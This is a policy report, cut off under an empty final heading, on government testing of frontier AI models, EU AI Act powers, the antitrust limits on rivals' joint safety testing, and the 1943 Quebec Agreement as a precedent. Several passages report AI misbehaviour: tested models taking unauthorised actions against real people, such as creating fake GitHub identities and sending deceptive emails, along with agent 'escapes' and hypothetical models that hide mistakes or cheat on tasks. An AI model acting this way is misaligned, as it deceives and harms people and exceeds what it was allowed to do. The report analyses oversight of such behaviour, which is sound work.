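The June order gave agencies until 1 August to turn its outline into a working framework. They met the deadline, then told a group of invited companies on 4 August that they would not publish the framework. Public knowledge of it comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the rulebook covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints. This lets them test nearly the same product that customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to retrain the model if officials find a problem.

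During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. If the reports are right, this term gives the government some control over a company's internal use of its model as well as over the public launch. It addresses a real danger, since an unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It would also burden a developer that relies on its newest model to write code, which may explain why the framework had to be voluntary.

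Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. This gap is strange because a developer can withdraw a closed model from sale but can't recall weights that other people have copied. It also exempts the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although their developers would probably not have volunteered them for testing.

### Whether voluntary access has become licensing

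In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner argues that the president now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access to it, and when it may be released to the public. An earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), sets out the argument more fully.

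OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that a government can delay a model's release without issuing an order. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. It said it was doing so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Altman called it "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the broad launch followed a day later, after a 13-day delay.

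A true licensing system would make it unlawful to release a model without permission. No general American rule does this, and the June order disclaims it. Lutnick's letter came closest, because for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. But the letter applied to models already on sale, and the department never announced a requirement for other companies.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also calls the system licensing "in disguise" and predicts retaliation against companies that decline to be tested. The Anthropic case only partly supports this, because Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department when the letter arrived, so the department was not punishing a company that had refused all testing. But the case suggests that cooperating with government testers gives a developer little protection.

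Critics on the right have reached much the same conclusion as Conner, who works for a left-leaning advocacy group. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary programme was really involuntary. This agreement makes partisan motives a less likely explanation for the criticism, but the critics all rely on the same two episodes, a fortnight apart. Later dealings look milder. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, with no public sign of a dispute.

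The evidence supports calling this a release veto, at least over closed models from the largest American developers. The government has shown that it can pull a model from the market and that a request can delay a launch. The limits of this power are less clear. A developer that ignored a request might well win in court, but the case could take much longer than the delay the developer wanted to avoid, so companies will probably comply even if they think the government is wrong.

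The term "licensing" arguably makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A developer applying for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal the decision. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the current approach "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

The Atlantic Council's article proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model. The government would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. The time limit would not have helped Anthropic, which got its models back after 19 days. The written finding might have helped, because officials would have had to explain why the flaw in Anthropic's models was worse than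 similar flaws in other models.

### Secrecy and its costs

The administration has not publicly explained why it is keeping the framework private. According to The Next Web, its best argument is that adversaries could learn from a published framework which abilities the government does and doesn't check. That is a good reason to hide test questions and perhaps some thresholds, but a poor one for hiding who conducts the review, how long it takes, or how a company can challenge the outcome.

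Trade secrets also justify some confidentiality. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face closer questions about their models' architecture and training data, and says that collecting these details could make federal systems a target. The order promises to protect intellectual property, but a company can't judge that promise without seeing the rules.

Another argument is that a developer will tell a tester more about a weakness if it expects help fixing it than if it expects an order to shut down. The Atlantic Council's article warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can trigger enforcement, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

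The same article proposes that export restrictions require a written finding from CAISI. This would make the problem harder, because CAISI would both advise companies that confide in it and issue findings that could take their products off the market. The government could reduce the conflict by giving developers a set period to fix any flaws they report themselves. Confidentiality alone would not help much, because developers worry about what the government will do with the information as well as who else will see it.

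Smaller developers complain instead that they don't know the rules. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, although *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found that some smaller companies did attend. Large developers still gain an advantage if they can plan a launch around thresholds that their competitors have to guess.

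Companies that release open weights avoid a government review, but they can't tell whether this exemption helps them. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. An unpublished review is a bad basis for that preference, since customers can't find out what the government checked.

More than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, have asked the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. Foreign customers also have an interest. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that Washington can switch off overnight, and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI for their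 use.

Outside researchers worry that government access will become a substitute for their own. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that researchers without a relationship with an AI company often can't get full access to its models and training data. Hatheway also doubts CAISI's independence because the agency calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That description doesn't show that CAISI's tests are weak, but outsiders can't check them without published results.

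### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should then receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

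The accord gives the government no access to models and no power over their release. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires publication. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) adds that the text doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories also differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed but were not named in CAISI's May announcement.

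The accord matters more as a change of attitude. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some evaluators have nevertheless met CAISI.

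Trump also spoke of naming an overseer and a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If that committee decided which auditors count as independent, the government would gain part of the selection right without passing a law.

The accord suggests that its steps might eventually become law. Several proposals predate it. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, and one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has objected to leaving that oversight to national security agencies. The Center for American Progress describes that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at rules for restricting models. Another bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Illinois is further along than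 Congress on audits, because its requirement for 2028 is already law.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to model access that American agencies have to request. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 92 lets it demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

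A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with revenue below €500 million. A developer with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The summer's break-ins may lead to the first serious use of these powers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission asked both companies about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It received their latest replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson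 confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which gives the companies an obvious defence. A Commission official told reporters that the exemption ends once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could instead be treated as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This approach looks somewhat stronger, because Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. A court might still decide that the duty doesn't cover unreleased models.

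American agencies therefore see models earlier than the Commission is likely to, but only as long as companies and the administration keep cooperating. The Commission has a firmer right, mainly over models already on sale, but uses it slowly. Lutnick's order removed two models from the market in an evening, whereas by early December the Commission had not announced a formal case over the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July.

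### Tests by several governments

Governments can also test models jointly. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each developer gave the institutes access to its model for a limited time. The institutes shared their findings with the developer before the launch and then published joint reports. The reports mostly listed each institute's results separately, so the institutes didn't have to agree on a single score, and readers could see where the two sets of results agreed. The reports contain little about who kept the transcripts or how the institutes would have resolved a disagreement over the wording.

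A wider network of institutes avoided the problem of access in its first joint exercise that November. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so each institute could run its own copy without a developer's approval. Open-weight models are good for comparing testing methods, but testing them doesn't give governments access to the closed models they usually most want to see before release.

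For those models, one government can block another's test. Taken literally, Lutnick's letter barred the British institute's foreign staff from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless Anthropic obtained a licence. In July, after the controls ended, the institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and some safeguards turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours and said its researchers did not fully understand why the models had acted against real targets.

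The British institute published these findings. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could block the institute's next such report by withholding the model, even with no say over what the institute publishes.

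## What competition law allows rivals to agree

Two competing developers planning joint tests have to think about competition law more carefully than the American and British institutes had to for theirs, because courts can treat an agreement between rivals as illegal even if both sides meant well. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of identifying them.

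### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement. The companies can't defend themselves by showing that the price was fair or the motive was good. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can respond with evidence of a benefit to competition, such as a better product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a plaintiff can win without proving that the companies' safety concerns were insincere.

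A restriction that a lawful joint project needs will usually get this gentler treatment. For example, two developers that test each other's models might each promise not to use the results for distillation. These promises limit competition slightly, but neither developer would allow the testing without them. If the two also agreed not to launch a model before Christmas, a court would probably assess that agreement separately, because it has nothing to do with the tests.

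An agreement between rivals can break competition law even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that companies can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The ruling is a serious problem for an agreement to slow AI development, which rests on a similar argument. Joint testing is easier to defend because customers may want a better-tested product, which counts as a benefit to competition.

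### The terms of a joint evaluation, by risk

No court seems to have ruled on a joint AI evaluation, so the ratings below are inferences from the general tests.

| Term | Legal risk | Reason | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Better tests help every developer, and each stays free to compete | Publish the methods, or let smaller developers use them |
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | The information is technical, and a fix protects users | Share the attack and the fix, but no customer or launch details |
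| Sharing unreleased plans | High | Rivals that know each other's plans may compete less hard | Show the plans only to an outside tester or a separate team |
| Agreeing release dates | Very high | It limits what customers can buy, and a court might condemn it without studying the effects | Each developer sets its own date after seeing the results |
| Giving a rival a release veto | Very high | A competitor decides whether customers get a competing product | The rival reports its concern, and the developer or a government decides |

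A law firm's briefing on Mondaq makes much the same distinction. It treats model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer topics for rivals to share information about, and capabilities, release timing, training spending and the pace of innovation as riskier ones.

Capabilities are hard to keep confidential in a joint evaluation because many evaluations measure them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoided this problem by testing models that were already on sale, and the 2026 draft deal was also limited to such models. Testing unreleased models would be legally riskier. If OpenAI's testers learned that Anthropic's next model was well behind their own, OpenAI might delay its launch or raise its prices, and customers would lose out even though the companies had never discussed launch dates or prices.

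A rival's release veto is risky because the rival could use it to harm a competitor. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1982, an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device also helped run the engineering society committee that interpreted the boiler code. The executive helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's salespeople showed it to customers. The Court held the society itself liable. An AI standards body that let developers rule on each other's models could face the same kind of claim.

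Taking a concern to the government is much safer, because American law generally protects companies that petition officials, even when they do it to hurt a competitor. The version of Musk's plan in which the government steps in after a rival's warning is therefore easier to defend than one in which the rivals decide.

Developers can also face antitrust claims for excluding others. If they all agreed to hire only evaluators from a common list, an evaluator left off it could allege a boycott. AI Central mentions an argument in the journal ProMarket that Anthropic's Project Glasswing could violate Section 1. This consortium scans critical infrastructure for security flaws, and its members get exclusive access to a powerful model. The argument is untested, but a testing pact that gave members early access to each other's models would be open to the same argument.

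A developer acting alone can ask its evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. But if several developers agree not to hire each other's testers, they could face a claim that the agreement is per se illegal, unless the joint project needed it.

### The guidance and the gap since 2024

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The guidelines included "safety zones", where the agencies would normally not object. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts remained. A joint test by two developers might have qualified for the second zone, but an agreement among all the leading developers probably would not have. Neither zone protected agreements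 that were illegal per se.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, has said this "left millions of businesses in the dark". In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacements, and comments closed in May. The International Center for Law & Economics submitted a comment proposing a safety zone for research collaborations with up to 25% of a market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress in July.

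In a narrower 2014 document, which is more useful for AI safety, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They had in mind technical material such as attack signatures and defences, not prices, output or business plans. A report that a certain prompt makes a model help with hacking fits this description well, but a report that a rival's next model is unusually good at hacking fits less well because it also reveals the rival's progress.

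Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information for defensive purposes. The act expires on 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. If the extension fails, developers will lose this protection while they are still arguing about a new one.

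A company can submit a specific plan in writing to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000, the Electric Power Research Institute got a favourable letter for a plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. The companies had agreed not to discuss prices, purchasing or future products. Two AI developers could submit a testing contract with similar limits.

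A letter doesn't bind the courts, the states or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find the department's reasoning persuasive. Companies can get firmer protection from the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. If a research venture notifies the agencies under this law, courts judge it under the rule of reason, and it pays actual rather than triple damages if it loses a private lawsuit. Some joint work on test methods could probably qualify, but an agreement on launch dates would not.

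The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidance on cooperation between AI developers. In September 2026, the Justice Department said it was considering an update to the 2014 statement. On 3 December it published guidance on AI, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes this as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's compliance programme.

### Whether developers need a waiver

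Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help it decide whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. Amodei later wrote in his September essay that the government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them, and would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

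Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane also saw no need for a waiver, and cited airlines as an industry whose members help each other with safety. The comparison fits incident reports and technical fixes, but it fits an agreement to slow down much less well, since airlines that jointly cut flights would be limiting output.

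Ferguson was hostile to an exemption. He said that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time make "all of my alarm bells go off", and he accused them of seeking barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to a broad exemption than to clear guidance, which his agency has not yet issued.

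Two Biden-era officials reached a similar conclusion. Lina Khan, who preceded Ferguson at the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. This may well be correct, but the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines under Khan and Kanter, so the two share responsibility for the uncertainty that Anthropic complains about.

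The Justice Department was the most welcoming. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was also running its antitrust division, said that anyone from a frontier lab who brought a concern to the department would get a meeting. He added that nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A meeting takes little effort and might reveal where the department would object, but a developer should still want the answer in writing because the division's leadership keeps changing. It had an acting head in April, Woodward led it in September, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Trump has nominated a third person, Adam Candeub.

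By early October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Much of this dispute goes away if we separate testing from slowing down. OpenAI, Khan and Kanter make a strong case that rivals can already share test methods and vulnerabilities, and Amodei makes a strong case that they can't safely agree to slow down without the government's help. The risk of private lawsuits is the best remaining argument for a law, because no official can promise that customers won't sue.

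In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts, and most wanted guidance without an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One asked for prompt replies to requests for business-review letters and warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that weighing safety against lost competition might conflict with the engineers' case and could lead courts to accept many other social goals as excuses.

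### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited exemption from competition law. According to NDTV Profit, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This would cover most of what a tester learns about a model's dangerous behaviour. As described, the exemption protects sharing information but not agreeing on how to respond to it, so it would offer little protection for a joint decision on release dates.

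Reports differ on how far the proposal got. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured the exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. A person familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of a defence bill. But the Congressional Record on GovInfo lists it as amendment 6561 to the Senate bill, "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators had not adopted it but could take it up later. Sponsors may have been promised its inclusion before any vote on it.

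The Senate bill then stalled. A vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July. The dispute was over war powers and spending, as is usual for such bills, not AI. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that in late November lawmakers still hoped to pass a final version by the end of the year. The exemption is therefore not law, and its chances depend on negotiations about a much larger bill.

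A more cautious amendment on the House Rules Committee website would deny companies an exemption if the attorney general or the FTC found that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. This would guard against abuse, but developers couldn't be sure they were protected until officials had reviewed their conduct, which is much the same position they are in today.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

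On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action in a federal court in California, with a single claim under Section 1. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint.

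The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public. Amodei proposed industry-wide coordination in an essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Altman and Hassabis also expressed support that day. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July. The companies could reply that praising the essay didn't commit them to following it. Courts require evidence of an agreement, so whether the companies made one may become the main issue.

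Prices haven't risen, so the plaintiffs needed an unusual theory of harm. They say subscribers pay for a steady flow of better models, so they are overpaying if improvement slows while the price stays the same. Suppose 5 million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that a slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5%. Their loss would be $60 million a year, or $180 million after the tripling required by law. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected products already on sale.

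Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow development for safety, but object to a private deal as a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

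The court has not certified a class or ruled on the claim. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. The plaintiffs treat safety meetings as evidence of a conspiracy, though the suit doesn't challenge joint testing. A company lawyer who reads the complaint will want every future meeting with a rival to have an agenda, a record and a narrow subject.

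### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum shows how rivals can cooperate regularly within such limits. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern that are tied to public safety and national security risks.

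The first two subjects are close to the cybersecurity information sharing that the agencies accepted in 2014. If one member finds a prompt that defeats safeguards on several companies' models, it can warn the others before criminals find it. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is more delicate, but a member could warn that models are starting to give useful help with a pathogen without revealing its next model's scores or launch date. The agreement covers warnings and doesn't give members a vote on each other's releases.

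The agreement has limits as a precedent, since no court has examined it and the Forum has published little about how members use it. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese copying of their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wouldn't comment on the case that month but said the department monitors such sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

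### Separate teams, intermediaries and independent decisions

Companies that must exchange sensitive information often set up a separate group called a clean team. Its members can see the rival's material but take no part in decisions about products, prices or releases, and often stay out of those decisions for some months afterwards. If Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic's clean team might learn that an unreleased OpenAI model hides its mistakes when a user is in a hurry. The team could give Anthropic's developers the test to check Claude for the same fault, but could not tell them OpenAI's score or launch date.

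This protection makes a testing team harder to staff, because the people best able to test a frontier model are often those who build one, and a developer may not want to keep them away from its own products for half a year. A separate team also can't ask product engineers to help explain a strange result if the question would reveal too much. SEMATECH's practice of borrowing engineers and returning them to their employers would be hard to combine with a strict version of this rule.

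Developers can avoid some of these problems by each giving its material to an outside evaluator, such as METR, that shares only general findings with the others. But an average across too few developers can reveal individual results. If an evaluator reports that two developers' models cheat on 6% of tasks on average, the developer whose own figure is 4% can work out that the other's is 8%. With five developers, it would learn only the average of the other four. Federal guidance on health-care surveys, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, called for at least five contributors and data at least three months old.

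Competitors can't make an illegal agreement legal by using an intermediary. Legal 500 reports that a federal appeals court has revived claims over pricing software that allegedly combined competitors' private data and gave them common recommendations. An evaluator that collected five developers' launch plans and advised all of them to wait until June could create the same problem. It would face less legal risk if it told each developer separately what was wrong with its model.

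Independent release decisions are the most important protection and probably the easiest to adopt. The contract can state that each developer alone decides whether and when to release its model, and that neither will discuss release dates with the other. A developer that delays a launch after a bad result should record its own reasons, so it can later show that it acted on the evidence and not on a promise to a rival. The Mondaq briefing also says that a company may choose to pace its own models, and that the risk is greater when competitors do so together.

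These protections fit testing fairly well, because a tester can report a danger without controlling what happens next. But they also make it hard for rivals to guarantee by contract that anyone will act on the report. A developer that wants the results to bind its competitor will usually need a government to impose that requirement.

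## The Quebec Agreement: a mutual veto between two governments

A government can bind companies by law, but usually no higher authority can enforce an agreement between two governments. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 to govern British and American work on building the atomic bomb together. Each country promised to share information and not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain lost most of its access soon after the war and gave up its veto in January 1948.

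### How access stopped

British scientists had led the field at first. In July 1941 a government committee code-named MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, and its report helped persuade the United States to start serious work on one. In October Roosevelt suggested that the two countries run the effort jointly. Churchill took until December to reply, and the programmes stayed separate.

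A year later the positions had reversed. *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* (Brown) recounts that Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset". Some American officials had already decided they could manage alone. On 14 December 1942 James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, set out the case in a letter to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises the letter. Conant thought the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to help win the war they were both fighting. Britain was not producing the explosive material for a bomb, so he argued that telling it how would not help. He expected that Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water or uranium ore, but thought the United States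 could cope.

The next day Bush asked American leaders for "clear instructions" on what to share with the British (Bush, 1942, *Present Status and Future Program*). Roosevelt agreed that month to limit the exchange to what Britain could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing information on bomb design, plutonium and heavy water production. The British then stopped sending scientists, and the Americans ended the exchange altogether. In February 1943 Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's adviser, that the War Department was asking about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*).

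British officials looked into building a bomb alone and estimated that it would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that the bomb would probably come too late for the war in Europe. They unanimously preferred to approach Washington again. The Americans wanted much less from Britain than Britain wanted from them, mainly the help of the physicist James Chadwick and one or two others. Churchill got a promise from Roosevelt in May, but Roosevelt did not tell Bush, so nothing changed until the two sides negotiated in July and August.

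### The terms

The whole agreement fitted on four pages of notepaper. The table follows the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943).

| Subject | What the two governments agreed | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb against each other | Never | Nobody; the ban had no exceptions |
| Using it against anyone else | Only with "each other's consent" | Either government could refuse |
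| Telling third parties about the work | Only "by mutual consent" | Either government could refuse |
| Post-war industrial and commercial benefits | Britain would accept terms that the president considered fair | The American president |
| Research information | "Full and effective" exchange between people working on the same part of the field | The two governments, with a joint committee to settle disputes |
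| Designing, building and running large plants | Only such exchange as would help finish the bomb soonest | The joint committee, which had to approve each arrangement |

The veto over use was formally mutual, but in practice it restricted only the Americans, because only the United States was going to have bombs in the near future. Churchill accepted the clause on industry, which restricted only the British, because American officials suspected that the director of the British project, who came from the chemical company ICI, wanted American knowledge for a profitable industry after the war.

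Britain got less access than the phrase "full and effective" suggests. The two countries had agreed not to duplicate large plants, so few British scientists would work on that part of the field and be entitled to learn about it. This was close to what Conant had wanted. The historian Robert Norris argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the clause on plants gave General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, the language he needed to withhold information.

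The preamble described the purpose as finishing the work for "the present War". But the agreement had no end date and no procedure for leaving, so the partners could later disagree about which promises still applied after the war.

### The Combined Policy Committee

The Combined Policy Committee, made up of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, administered the agreement from Washington. Its members were to agree on a programme of work, divide up scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant. The committee had no voting rule, unlike Intelsat, which later used weighted votes. Members remained under the control of their own governments, so the committee would not settle a dispute that the governments could not.

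The committee was Anderson's main gain from the negotiations, but it met only eight times in two years. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, learned he was its chairman on the morning of the first meeting. Four leading British scientists had reached North America on the day Roosevelt and Churchill signed, expecting to start work. American officials didn't learn what was in the agreement for another two weeks, and the scientists went home. The partners settled the detailed rules in December.

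After that, British scientists did important work, and four of them led groups at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They saw much less of the factories. Chadwick visited Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium, only once. A British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal could get data from American research reactors, but not data from Hanford's reactors or any information on how to separate plutonium. The British therefore had more access where they could speed up the American bomb than where the knowledge would have helped them build their own plants.

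Conant had also feared leaks, and he was right. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was the most significant wartime atomic spy. But Wellerstein adds that Conant was wrong to think the British had nothing to contribute, and that Fuchs was among those who made major contributions.

### Buying uranium together

In June 1944 the partners created the Combined Development Trust under the committee to buy uranium and thorium ore for both governments. They wanted to secure their own supply and keep ore away from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. The most important supplier was the Belgian Congo. The Belgian foreign minister's letter in the Office of the Historian's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*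 records that the Trust signed for both governments when it bought that ore.

The two governments split the costs equally, though this could be awkward in practice. The company selling the Congo ore wanted a clause tying the price to gold, to protect it against changes in the value of money, but American law did not allow the US negotiators to agree to one. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from late 1945, Britain accepted a gold clause on its half and the United States paid a 15% premium on the other half. On a $10 million contract, the United States would have paid $5.75 million, and Britain $5 million plus or minus any adjustment for gold. The committee agreed to treat these as equal obligations even if the final sums differed.

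On 4 July 1945 the committee allocated all the ore to the United States for the rest of the war, except any surplus beyond what the weapons required. The British members pointed out that this would leave Britain with no reserve. After Japan's surrender, in the *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* (Office of the Historian), they asked that half go to the United States and half to Britain and Canada, in line with how the partners had financed the Trust.

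In July 1946 the partners agreed, as an interim measure, to split the ore equally between Britain and the United States. Britain had no plants ready to use its share, so its ore piled up while the American programme ran short. By then this stockpile was probably Britain's best bargaining chip.

### British consent to the use of the bomb

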